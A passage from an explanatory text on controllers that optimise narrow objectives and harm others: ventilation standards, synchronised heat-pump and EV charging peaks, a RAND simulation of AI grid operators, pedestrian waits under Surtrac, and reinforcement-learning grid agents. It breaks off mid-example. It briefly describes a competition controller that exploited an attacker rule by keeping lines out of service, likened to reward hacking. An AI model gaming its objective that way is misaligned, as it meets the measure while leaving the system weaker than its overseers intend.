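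ASHRAE reduced its ventilation rates in steps. Its 1973 standard allowed 5 cfm per person in some spaces, such as auditoriums, but recommended more. Its first energy standard, in 1975, specified the minimum rates. The 1981 edition of the ventilation standard dropped the higher recommendations and made 5 cfm the base rate wherever smoking was prohibited. The US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Sick Building Syndrome* (1991) gives the usual shorter account, in which conservation measures after the 1973 oil embargo cut the standard from about 15 cfm per person to 5, and ASHRAE later returned to 15.

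| Minimum outdoor air per person | 1973 | 1981, no smoking | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 15 cfm | 5 cfm | 20 cfm |
| Classrooms | 10 cfm | 5 cfm | 15 cfm |

Stanke recounts in *Ventilation Through the Years* that the science had barely changed between 1973 and 1981, but the energy crisis put pressure on the committee. Janssen adds in *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality* that one aim of the standard's 1978 review was to justify the minimum rates. The committee found no technical data showing that 5 cfm was too little in a room without smoke or other strong pollutants, and it treated this lack of evidence of harm as support for the lower rate.

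The 1981 rules also had a loophole. An office where people smoked was supposed to get 20 cfm per person. Some designers reasoned that if a third of the occupants smoked, they could supply 20 cfm for each smoker and 5 cfm for everyone else, which averaged 10 cfm per person, half of what the committee had intended. Others assumed that a new building would be smoke-free and installed cheaper equipment, but later tenants allowed smoking.

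By 1989, when Janssen chaired the committee, new research had found that more than a fifth of people entering a room at 5 cfm per person noticed unpleasant body odour. At 15 cfm, about 80 per cent of visitors were satisfied. But people get used to odours within minutes, and about 80 per cent of those already in the room were satisfied at 5 cfm. The committee went by the visitors' judgement, partly because complaints about indoor air were rising. Both groups judged smell, which is a poor guide to pollutants that people cannot detect.

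The committee also had some evidence from four US Army training centres, where recruits in newer, energy-efficient barracks had at least 45 per cent more respiratory infections than those in older ones. Janssen calculates that the newer barracks supplied about 1.8 cfm of outdoor air per person, compared with at least 14.4 cfm in the older ones. The study is therefore better evidence about extremely low ventilation in crowded dormitories than about an office at 5 cfm, and the barracks may have differed in other ways.

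Later studies give moderate support for higher ventilation rates. *Sick building syndrome* refers to symptoms, such as headaches and irritated eyes, that have no identified cause and ease soon after people leave a building. *Energy and Cost Associated with Ventilating Office Buildings in a Tropical Climate* cites a review by Fisk and colleagues, which estimated that these symptoms become about 23 per cent more common (confidence interval 12 to 32 per cent) when outdoor air falls from 10 to 5 litres per second per person (roughly 20 to 10 cfm). Manuel (2006), in *Occupational Health*, reports on a meta-analysis that also linked more outdoor air to better performance at work.

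The safe minimum ventilation rate is still uncertain. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* cites a review in which the lowest rate without reported harm was about 6 to 7 litres per second per person, while earlier reviews had put it at 10 or even 15. The 1981 standard's 5 cfm was about 2.5 litres per second, well below all of these figures. But *Reducing burden of disease from residential indoor air exposures in Europe* describes the direct evidence linking ventilation and health as quite limited, and EPA says only that inadequate ventilation is "thought to be" an important factor in sick building syndrome.

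Indoor Air Bulletin, a trade newsletter, called it a myth that saving energy caused most indoor pollution, because most sources of pollutants have little to do with conservation and indoor air was often bad before 1973. But it named inappropriate cuts in ventilation as one of only two conservation measures that directly raise pollutant levels.

Eto and Meyer of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory simulated a typical office building in 13 North American cities and found that raising ventilation from 5 to 20 cfm increased energy operating costs by less than 5 per cent. Fisk and colleagues later estimated that raising ventilation in US offices to 10 litres per second per person would bring benefits of $5.6 billion a year, through fewer symptoms, less absence and better work. That estimate depends on uncertain health evidence, but an employer who ventilated less to save a few per cent on energy could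 lose more money than it saved through sick or tired staff.

The 1989 standard also let controllers supply very little outdoor air to nearly empty rooms. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a building can use carbon dioxide sensors to estimate how many people are present and reduce the outdoor air when there are few. Janssen supported this method but warned that carpets, furniture and computers give off pollutants even when few people are there. In 1999, ASHRAE proposed separate minimum rates for people and for floor area. For a 1,000-square-foot office with one person in it, the proposal would raise the minimum from 20 cfm to about 83 cfm.

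## Many controllers optimising separately on one grid

A controller in one building can also affect people in other buildings, because they share power lines and transformers. Engineers can size a street's transformer for much less than the sum of every home's maximum demand, because neighbours rarely run all their big appliances at the same time. But controllers that solve the same problem with the same information tend to run appliances at the same time. This load synchronisation can overload equipment even if every controller serves its owner well. A test in a single home would show the saving but not the overload, because one home adds too little load to cause it.

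### Thermostats that turn up the heat at six

Many thermostats let a home cool overnight and warm it again before the occupants get up. This night setback saves energy because a cooler house loses less heat. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied the effect of night setback on demand in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022). They used data from 2,200 New York customers of Ecobee, which also supplied the thermostat data for the Michigan study.

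*Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds* (Rives, 2022) reports that energy use in these homes jumped at around 6:05 a.m., an hour before daylight. The average morning peak was 40 per cent higher than in earlier estimates of heating demand, which hadn't allowed for homes reheating after automatic setbacks. (Rives describes the 40 per cent as the jump at that hour, but the passage of the paper that Utility Dive quotes compares the peak with earlier estimates.) Households don't have to coordinate for this to happen, because homes that keep the same default schedule will start heating at the same minute.

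Suppose 1,000 homes each have a heat pump that draws 1 kilowatt (kW) to hold a steady temperature and 3 kW for the hour it takes to reheat the home in the morning.

| Recovery starts | Peak demand | Last home is warm at |
|---|---|---|
| All at 6:00 | 3,000 kW | 7:00 |
| Spread evenly from 5:00 to 7:00 | 2,000 kW | 8:00 |
| Spread evenly from 4:00 to 6:00 | 2,000 kW | 7:00 |

With the starts spread over two hours, at most 500 homes are recovering at any moment. If the local equipment can carry 2,500 kW, only the first schedule overloads it. Under the second schedule, however, half the homes are still warming up after 7:00. Under the third, all the homes are warm by 7:00, but the average home starts heating an hour earlier and loses part of its saving.

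A household that changes only its own start time can lower the 3,000 kW peak by 2 kW, or less than 0.1 per cent. It bears all the inconvenience of the change, and if electricity costs the same all night, the change does not lower its bill.

Zhang told Utility Dive that heat pumps were still too rare in 2022 to strain the grid, so the problem was a forecast. At Cornell's graduate housing, where simultaneous starts could have caused trouble, the heat pumps already came on after a randomised delay. Zhang was more worried that the morning peak comes before solar farms produce much power, so gas plants have to supply it, and a delay of a few minutes doesn't change that. Zhang's preferred remedy is much better insulation, which reduces the demand for heat at any hour. The study also found that the wind is strongest on average when heating demand is highest, so wind farms could supply some of the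 extra power.

Demand response can synchronise appliances too. Thermostats normally switch heaters and air conditioners on and off at different moments. In *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012), a large group of such appliances drew a steady 60 MW until a signal switched them all off for ten minutes. When the signal ended, demand rose above 100 MW because so many appliances came on together, and then kept swinging up and down. An operator who turned off air conditioners to get through a shortage could therefore cause another shortage minutes later.

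### Electric cars and cheap electricity at night

Many utilities charge less for electricity at night, and owners of electric cars often set a timer for the moment the cheap period begins. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reports a "timer peak" at that moment in several utility trials. It also cites studies in which transformers aged faster under such tariffs than under unmanaged charging. This can happen while electric cars are uncommon overall, because their owners tend to live near one another.

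Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested a night tariff in a field experiment in Canada. The tariff moved charging out of the expensive hours as intended, but created new, larger peaks in the cheap hours. These peaks exceeded local capacity limits more often and would require earlier upgrades.

When many electric cars start charging as a cheap tariff begins, the peak can be several times larger than with unmanaged charging. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of the problem, including two simulations of a South Australian network by Wu and colleagues. In one, 1,000 cars on timers drew up to 3,688 kW, compared with 871 kW when their owners paid a flat price and plugged in on arrival. In the other, every car was electric and every owner used the night tariff. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared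 with 5 under a flat price. Staggering the start of the cheap period avoided the overloads.

Software that follows a changing price can synchronise car charging even more tightly than timers do. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a winter week on a rural German network with 99 connections and a transformer that can carry about 250 kW. Thirty per cent of the connections had an electric car, and thirty per cent had a heat pump.

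| How the cars and heat pumps run | Peak load, as a share of the transformer's rating | Hours above the rating |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 37.9% | 0 |
| Cars start at 18:00, or on arrival if later | 137.6% | 4.25 |
| Cars start at random times around 18:00 | 78.5% | 0 |
| Each device minimises its own cost | 253.2% | 7 |
| One controller minimises everyone's total cost, within a transformer limit | 102.4% | 12.75 |
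| One controller minimises the peak | 37.9% | 0 |

When each device minimised its own cost, it ran at full power in the cheapest quarter-hours, even when others cost only slightly more. Thirty chargers at 11 kW and thirty heat pumps at 8 kW add up to 570 kW, more than twice what the transformer can carry, without counting any other household load. The controller that minimised total cost was constrained by the transformer's limit and scheduled load up to it in the cheap hours. Because the constraint left out reactive power and losses, the load stayed about 2 per cent above the transformer's rating for nearly 13 hours.

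A price signal can move such a peak without removing it. Hein and colleagues added a network fee that was low from midnight to 6 a.m. and high in the evening. With real prices, the weekly peak occurred in the low-fee period in 99 of 104 weeks, up from 53 without the fee, and kept at least 90 per cent of its height. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) reports a similar result for heating, in which homes that optimised separately against one price removed the old morning and evening peaks but created new ones just before them.

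### Whether prices would spread the charging out

Hirth argues that most simulations exaggerate these peaks because they treat the price as fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price. Suppose that hour costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the next one costs 12. Cars charge in the cheaper hour until its price also reaches 12 cents, and after that they spread over both. Of the 38 simulations in Hirth's review, 34 left out this effect on price, including the one by Hein and colleagues.

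Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged when power was cheap and could sell power back when it was expensive. When prices did not respond to the charging, the local peak was 260 per cent higher than without these cars, after allowing for the growth in electricity use. When prices did respond, it was only 5 per cent higher. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes the same argument about home batteries.

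This feedback depends on electricity retailers anticipating how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. It also works through the national price, which barely changes if the cars are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. When only a quarter of local networks had such fleets, the peak in those networks rose by about three quarters. The feedback also can't spread out timers that follow a tariff with the same cheap hours every night, like the one in the Canadian experiment. The 253 per cent in the German simulation is therefore most plausible for a street that adopts price-following cars and heat pumps well before the rest of the country.

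### Staggered and managed charging

The simplest remedy is to give cars different start times. *Large-Scale Scenarios of Electric Vehicle Charging with a Data-Driven Model of Control* (2021) modelled home charging on a regional scale. Timers set for the start of the cheap period caused a spike of about 3 gigawatts. When 40 per cent of drivers with home chargers had start times spread hourly from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m., the peak fell below that of uncontrolled charging.

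Staggered charging makes some drivers wait. Suppose twelve cars each need two hours at 11 kW, and power is cheap from midnight to six. If all twelve start at midnight, they draw 132 kW. If four start at midnight, four at two and four at four, they never draw more than 44 kW, and all are charged by six. But if a driver in the last group has to leave for a hospital at three in the morning, her car will not have charged at all. If the same people are always in the last group, they bear this risk every night. Changing the order each night would spread the risk among all the drivers.

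A central controller can take each driver's plans into account. According to Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), most such programmes charge the car to its target level by the time the driver needs it and let drivers override a delay. Central control works only if drivers state their plans correctly and let someone else control the charger. In the Canadian experiment, central control reduced the transformer capacity needed, and Bailey and colleagues report that drivers tolerated it well.

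### RAND's simulation of AI on a shared grid

So far every controller has harmed the others by doing what its owner wanted. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, examined what happens when controllers also make mistakes. In their game, some operators run power plants and choose how much to generate. Others, called load aggregators, buy power on behalf of many customers and choose how much to use. In simplified form, each operator's payoff is

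payoff = own benefit − own cost − *λ* × |consumption + losses − generation|

The last term is a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The weight *λ* is large, and every operator bears the whole penalty, so one operator's mistake hurts them all. Overall welfare is the sum of the benefits minus the costs, with the mismatch penalty subtracted once.

At each step, one randomly chosen operator makes a new choice, unless a communication failure has cut it off. The operator is most likely to choose the option with the highest payoff, but occasionally picks a bad one. Operators with AI can consider every option, while those without it consider only options close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran the game with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI users among the plant operators and the same number among the aggregators. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case.

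With one AI user of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum. With a few more, it reached the maximum faster and mostly stayed there. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this best case had three or six of each type.) As the number grew further, welfare rose even faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse state and seldom recovered. Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could make the grid less efficient if nothing restricts its actions, a large share of operators use it, and it sometimes makes inefficient choices.

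To see why all three conditions matter, suppose that supply and demand match, and that operators without AI can change their output or load by at most 10 MW at a time. If one of them makes a mistake, the next can correct it. If an operator with AI wrongly cut generation by 300 MW, operators without AI would need 30 moves to correct it. Another operator with AI could correct it in one move, but could also make a large mistake of its own. Operators without AI act as a buffer because their mistakes are small.

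Tapia and colleagues also gave AI users other advantages, one at a time: more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures, or a higher chance of picking the best option. None of these caused the same collapse. When they restricted AI users to nearby options as well, welfare stabilised below the level it had reached with only a few AI users. Limiting AI can therefore prevent large mistakes but also reduce its benefits.

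The result is weak evidence about real grids. The game contains no machine-learning system, and "AI" only means a wider choice of actions. It tests one decision algorithm, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier paper that introduced it. The model has no power lines that can overload and no central operator who could tell several companies to act together. It also never combines a wide choice of actions with fewer mistakes, the combination a company would hope to get from AI.

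### A cold week in Europe

An earlier RAND study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), tested several applications of AI in a computer model of the power system. RAND's account of the work describes a very cold week in Europe when the grid struggled to keep homes warm. Load reduction, in which AI runs the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently, more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. Load shifting, which moves demand to cheaper hours, had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. AI control of wind farms saved almost nothing, and combining applications did not always improve energy security.

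The two RAND studies reach different conclusions mainly because AI has a different job in each. In the European model, it reduces buildings' power use, and during a shortage every megawatt saved helps, whatever other buildings do. In the game, it lets operators make larger moves, which help only if the rest of the system can balance them. The European study also covers erratic AI decisions in a separate list of risks, whereas in the game such decisions cause the collapse.

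Load shifting is harder to compare because it smoothed demand in the European model but caused the 253 per cent peak in the German one. The European study used PyPSA, software that normally finds the cheapest way to run the whole system. Such a model can move demand to the hours where it helps most, much like the central controllers in the German simulation. Separate devices that follow one price can all shift their demand to the same hour. Night setback both reduces and shifts demand. A model that adds up a week's energy would count the saving, but the overload at six in the morning appears only in one that tracks the load on each local transformer.

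## Traffic signals that minimise delay for vehicles

Giving one street at a junction more green time means giving another more red. In the United States, engineers have traditionally divided this time to minimise delay for motor vehicles, with little attention to people on foot or on bicycles, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022). The burden on pedestrians is easier to calculate than most of the burdens on users of buildings and power grids, because two short formulas cover much of it.

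### Webster's formula

A traffic signal repeats a cycle in which each group of movements gets a green in turn. Every change wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and the next gets moving. Short cycles waste more of each hour on these changes, while long cycles keep drivers waiting longer on red. Webster's formula gives the cycle length that minimises vehicle delay, and teaching material from the University of Idaho describes it as the most prevalent method:

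*C* = (1.5*L* + 5)/(1 − *Y*)

*C* is the cycle length in seconds, and *L* is the time lost to signal changes in each cycle. *Y* measures how full the junction is. To calculate it, an engineer divides the traffic in the busiest lane of each group of movements by what that lane could carry on a permanent green, then adds up the results.

If *L* is 12 seconds, the best cycle lasts 77 seconds at *Y* = 0.70 and 153 seconds at *Y* = 0.85, so increasing traffic by about a fifth doubles the cycle. As *Y* approaches 1, the formula's cycle length grows without limit. According to *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority*, the formula is less suitable for junctions near saturation. Engineers usually cap the cycle at about 90 to 120 seconds.

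### How long pedestrians wait

The National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022) gives a formula for average pedestrian delay from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference for traffic engineers:

average delay = (*C* − *g*)²/(2*C*)

Here *g* is the walking period, the part of each cycle in which pedestrians may start to cross. If people arrive at random, a share (*C* − *g*)/*C* of them arrive outside the walking period and wait (*C* − *g*)/2 seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula, which applies to people who cross the road in one stage.

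With a walking period of 20 seconds, Webster's two cycles have these effects:

| How full the junction is (*Y*) | Cycle | Average wait | Longest wait | Pedestrians who wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 77 s | 21 s | 57 s | None |
| 0.85 | 153 s | 58 s | 133 s | 48% |

A cap of 120 seconds would reduce the average wait at the busier junction to 42 seconds, which is still twice the wait at the quieter one.

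The walking period can be extended beyond 20 seconds when the cycle gets longer, but often it isn't. The engineering consultancy Mead & Hunt (2022) explains that most signal controllers default to the minimum walking period, typically seven seconds, unless an engineer sets a longer one. With seven seconds to start crossing, pedestrians would wait 70 seconds on average in the 153-second cycle.

The software that engineers typically use to time signals does not calculate pedestrian delay, according to another consultancy, Kittelson (2022), so an engineer may never see these figures. Vehicles at a junction can therefore wait an average of 20 seconds while pedestrians wait as long as 80 seconds, for instance where they must press a button to cross a main road.

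### Crossing against the signal

People who wait too long may cross on red. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Capacity Analysis of Pedestrian and Bicycle Facilities* recommended a table for the *Highway Capacity Manual* that divides average delay into six bands. The likelihood that people will disobey the signal rises from low in the shortest band, under 10 seconds, to very high in the longest. Kittelson reports that the manual's 2000 edition started the longest band at 60 seconds.

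The junction in the example moves from the third band to the fifth, with an average wait two seconds below the threshold for the worst band. Many pedestrians may still lose patience, since nearly half of them wait over a minute. An inconvenience that the objective omits can therefore become a danger to pedestrians and to drivers who have a green light.

The size of that danger is uncertain. The table gives only broad labels, and its predictions cover disobedience rather than collisions. TRL, a British transport research company, acknowledged in a report for the UK Department for Transport that knowledge of how signal strategies affect accidents was limited.

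A trial in London supports the link between waiting and disobedience. The city tested signals that stay green for pedestrians until a vehicle approaches. According to Future Transport News' *Pedestrian priority traffic signals successful in London*, the average signal was green for pedestrians for an extra 56 minutes a day, and compliance with red lights rose by 13 per cent, with virtually no impact on traffic. These signals probably suit crossings with regular gaps between vehicles much better than a junction at *Y* = 0.85, where there are few gaps.

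### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

Webster's formula produces a fixed plan, while adaptive signals change their timing in response to the traffic they detect. Surtrac, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, began running at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in June 2012.

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a signal control system in which a computer at each junction uses cameras to detect vehicles and groups them into clusters. The computer treats each cluster as a job waiting for the same machine and searches for the order that minimises their total delay. It can revise this schedule every second, and it sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming their way. The ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and other safety limits. But Surtrac's installers raised the maximums to allow longer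 greens, which also allows longer reds on the cross street.

Smith and colleagues drove the 12 busiest routes through the area before and after the change. Travel time fell by 26 per cent, waiting time by 41 per cent and estimated emissions by 21 per cent. They made only three runs per system at each of four times of day, plus one extra Friday run per system. The two sets of runs were three months apart. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the percentages are rough.

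Despite the average gains, four of the 12 routes got worse in the morning rush. The test did not cover quieter routes or measure how long pedestrians waited. Smith and colleagues listed faster service for pedestrians who press the button among future improvements.

Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reports that pedestrians and cyclists waited longer at corners while cars idled less. Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling and walking group BikePGH, said in The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart* that pressing the walk button did not seem to bring the green any sooner, and that in practice the system encouraged people to jaywalk. *CMU, Pittsburgh’s Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* (Daniels, 2015) reports that when the city extended Surtrac to an area near Bakery Square, pedestrians complained that the walk-light timing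 was confusing, and engineers had to adjust it.

These complaints and observations don't include before-and-after measurements of pedestrian waits. They are plausible because the original objective counted only vehicles and the cameras pointed at the road. Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer, Nick Ross, told Popular Science that the initial system was "very good at moving cars" but had flaws common to adaptive systems, many of which favour one form of transport to the detriment of others.

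A later upgrade suggests that some of the waiting was unnecessary. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* (2020) forecasts from selected junctions that better coordination between traffic and walk signals would increase the share of time for walking by 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the junction. In a 77-second cycle with a 20-second walking period, an increase of that size would cut the average wait from 21 seconds to between 12 and 18.

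By October 2022, the city's formal goals covered pedestrians. *City of Pittsburgh*, a presentation on its signal programme, listed less jaywalking and less delay for all modes of travel (Thompson-Graves, 2022). Pittsburgh was testing cameras that detect pedestrians and planned to buy an adaptive system that serves several modes.

### Detecting and weighting pedestrians

Surtrac's designers reply that their method isn't limited to cars. The scheduler can treat a group of pedestrians as another job, and a bicycle lane as another lane. They told Popular Science that the hard part is getting accurate data, because pedestrians stop, change direction and walk against the flow. So they turned to other sources, including a phone app for pedestrians. A controller that relied on the app would still give no weight to pedestrians who don't carry a phone or don't agree to share their location.

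Detection can also help people who walk slowly. American signals normally allow enough time to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second, but Kittelson cites research in which 26 per cent of adults over 60 walked more slowly than that. On a road 73 feet wide, the standard allows 21 seconds, but someone who walks at 2.8 feet per second needs 26. The City of Bellevue's *Safer Signals Pilot Program*, in Washington State, tests signals that detect slower pedestrians and extend the walking time without anyone pressing a button.

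Once a controller can detect pedestrians, its designer has to decide how much their waiting counts. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one controller to run eight signals along a real urban corridor and reduce delay for both pedestrians and vehicles. They estimated demand from Wi-Fi logs and video. Compared with fixed-time signals, the controller cut the average wait by up to 67 per cent for pedestrians and up to 52 per cent for vehicles.

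Both groups can gain because a fixed plan often gives green to an empty road. But these figures do not show how much including pedestrians adds to vehicle waits. To measure that, researchers would have to train a second controller on vehicle delay alone and compare the two. If the second controller cut vehicle waits by 60 per cent instead of 52, for example, vehicle waits would be 20 per cent longer with pedestrians included than without them.

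*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) counts people instead of vehicles. The controller's penalty at each moment is the number of people the signals are delaying, whether on foot, in cars or on buses. A delayed bus carrying 40 people therefore counts as much as 40 delayed cars with only a driver in each.

A controller that minimises total delay across people can still make a lone pedestrian wait a long time. Suppose that stopping traffic for her would delay 20 people in vehicles by 15 seconds each, or 300 person-seconds in total. The controller will make her wait for a natural gap if it predicts one within five minutes. Its objective gives her delay full weight but, like an objective that minimises total power cuts, ignores how unevenly the burden is shared.

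*DeCoR* (2026) addresses this problem with a reward that scores vehicles and pedestrians separately, combining the longest individual delay with the demand that has built up. The reward then combines the crossings' scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the worst crossings extra weight. An exponential penalty gives extreme delays even more weight.

### Guaranteeing a maximum wait

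A designer can also set a maximum wait as a constraint. How much this delays drivers depends heavily on how the signal uses its existing green time.

Suppose two equally busy streets meet at a junction with *Y* = 0.85 and 12 seconds of lost time, and each lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on green. Pedestrians cross while the traffic beside them has a green light, and they need the last 21 seconds of that green to finish crossing. The vehicle figures below come from Webster's formula for average vehicle delay.

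| Signal plan | Cycle | Walking period | Average vehicle delay | Average pedestrian delay | Longest pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise vehicle delay | 153 s | 20 s | 58 s | 58 s | 133 s |
| Same cycle, longest possible walking period | 153 s | 50 s | 58 s | 35 s | 103 s |
| 90-second maximum wait, fixed walking period | 110 s | 20 s | 69 s | 37 s | 90 s |
| 90-second maximum wait, longest possible walking period | 126 s | 36 s | 60 s | 32 s | 90 s |

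Extending the walking period to 50 seconds cuts the average pedestrian delay by 23 seconds without changing the cycle. In practice it would delay drivers slightly, because turning vehicles would have to give way to more people. The 90-second limit increases vehicle delay by 20 per cent with the fixed 20-second walking period, but by only about 4 per cent with the longest possible one. These percentages correspond to the price of fairness in load shedding. Most of the 20 per cent increase comes from leaving usable walking time idle.

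This junction could not meet a 60-second limit on pedestrian waiting time. The shortest cycle that can carry the traffic lasts 80 seconds and gives each street 34 seconds of green. Pedestrians need 21 of those seconds to cross, so they can start only during the first 13, and some would wait 67 seconds. To meet the limit, the city would have to reduce the traffic or change the crossing.

The conflict is much milder when traffic is light. *Exploring Thresholds for Timing Strategies on a Pedestrian Active Corridor* compared signals that share a common cycle, so that vehicles meet a run of greens, with signals that run independently. Pedestrians waited less when the signals ran independently. When traffic was below about 70 per cent of the main street's capacity, independent signals also gave the lowest combined delay for all users, but in heavier traffic the common cycle gave the lowest.

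Washington DC uses a compromise between the two. Mead & Hunt, which worked on the city's signals, describes running smaller junctions on half the main road's cycle, so that they stay in step with it but give pedestrians twice as many chances to cross. With a 20-second walking period, going from a 120-second cycle to a 60-second one would cut the average wait from 42 seconds to 13. The city also gives pedestrians a green signal in every cycle wherever an average of more than one person crosses every two cycles. As a result, people can cross at over 90 per cent of its signals without pressing a button.

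## Learned agents on transmission grids and the use of constraints

A traffic engineer can use a short formula to check whether a signal keeps pedestrian waits under a limit. No such formula exists for a controller that has learned by trial and error to run a power grid. Its designers can build limits into the training or check each action before the grid carries it out. Researchers have tested both approaches, almost entirely in simulation.

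### What a grid agent does

When a high-voltage line carries more than its rated load, it heats up, and automatic protection eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. A learned grid agent is a program trained with reinforcement learning to prevent this. In most simulations it acts every five minutes.

The agent can change the grid's topology, meaning the way its parts are connected, by switching a line on or off or by splitting a substation. Many substations have two busbars, which are heavy conductors that join lines, power plants and customers. Moving a line from one busbar to the other sends power along a different route. The agent can also change how much each plant generates, which engineers call redispatch for conventional plants and curtailment when it reduces wind or solar power.

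Switching to a different grid layout costs almost nothing, while redispatch means paying plant owners to change their planned output. But a single substation in the larger test grids can have over 65,000 possible layouts.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE, the French grid operator, and its partners launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes as an open benchmark for learned methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces how the entries changed from 2019 to 2023. Early winners learned to act only when a line was close to its limit, and to simulate their few most promising actions before choosing one. The winner of a 2022 competition borrowed from AlphaZero, a program for board games, and searched through sequences of actions. Rule-based programs without learning also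 took several top-three places.

Zetto and colleagues tested agents on the 14-substation grid from the first competition. An agent that did nothing kept the grid running for 10.5 per cent of a four-week episode. A basic learned agent kept it running for only 1.1 per cent, while their best search-based agent did so for 98.43 per cent. The best agent's reward depended only on whether the grid was still running. With a reward that combined several aims, the same kind of agent peaked at about 56 per cent. Researchers who judge agents by how long the grid keeps running therefore have a good reason to drop every other aim from the reward.

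Learning was not necessary to do well in the 2026 edition either. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry, a controller that uses conventional optimisation to propose actions and simulation to compare them. The controller completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a 118-bus grid. The team had added learned components to earlier versions, but these brought no detectable benefit.

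The controller also exploited a rule of the competition. A simulated attacker disconnects lines in each of three regions, but it cancels an attack if any line on its target list for that region is already out of service. So the controller kept one such line switched off in each region, a trick that resembles reward hacking except that people designed it. In 764 local test runs, the trick reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and increased the number of completed runs from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the trick and warn that a different attacker could exploit the lost spare capacity.

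### RL2Grid

The competition entries were hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of 39 tasks on the same simulator, developed with grid operators in France, Germany and Britain. The test grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and each episode covers a month in five-minute steps. Some tasks include planned maintenance, random line failures or batteries. An episode ends early if generation cannot meet demand or if part of the grid becomes cut off.

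At each step the agent receives the reward

*R* = *αR*<sub>survive</sub> + *βR*<sub>overload</sub> + *ηR*<sub>cost</sub>

The first term rewards keeping the grid running. The second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads and disconnected lines. The third penalises redispatch and energy losses. Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and kept those that performed best. For the switching tasks, these were 0.1 for the first term and 0.3 for each of the other two. The weights therefore reflect what helped the agents learn rather than how much harm an overload does.

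The table gives the share of the month that agents survived when they could choose among 50 switching actions. All the agents used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Two versions also followed rules based on operators' practice.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO that acts only when a line exceeds 95% of its limit | PPO that also restores the original layout when lines are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
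| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with random failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the largest grid, the best of these agents lasted only about eight days. Agents that used redispatch instead of switching did no better, surviving at most 25 per cent of the month. A 48-hour limit on training probably limited how well some of them performed. But Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided control among several agents in *MARL2Grid-TR* and found that current methods still perform poorly.

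### A limit on expected cost

The reward in RL2Grid puts a price on overloads, so an agent may accept one if it gains enough elsewhere. A constrained decision problem sets a limit instead:

maximise *J<sub>R</sub>*(*π*) subject to *J<sub>C</sub>*(*π*) ≤ *d*

Here *π* is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *J<sub>R</sub>* is the expected total reward over an episode, and *J<sub>C</sub>* is the expected total of a separate cost *C*, such as the number of overloads. The designer sets the limit *d*.

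Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single quantity. The Lagrangian method therefore combines the reward and the limit:

*L*(*π*, *λ*) = *J<sub>R</sub>*(*π*) − *λ*(*J<sub>C</sub>*(*π*) − *d*)

The multiplier *λ* is a penalty weight that changes during training. The agent runs for a while, and the training program measures its average reward and cost. The program then adjusts the policy to increase *L* at the current value of *λ*. Next, it updates the multiplier:

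*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *k*(*J<sub>C</sub>* − *d*))

*λ* rises when the average cost is above the limit, making overloads less attractive, and falls when the cost is below it. The step size *k* sets how fast *λ* changes. The cycle then repeats.

For example, suppose an agent saves 12*x* − *x*²/2 hundred euros a week by letting lines overload *x* times, and the limit is four overloads a week. For a given multiplier, the agent's best choice is *x* = 12 − *λ*, or zero if that is negative. With *k* = 0.5, training proceeds like this:

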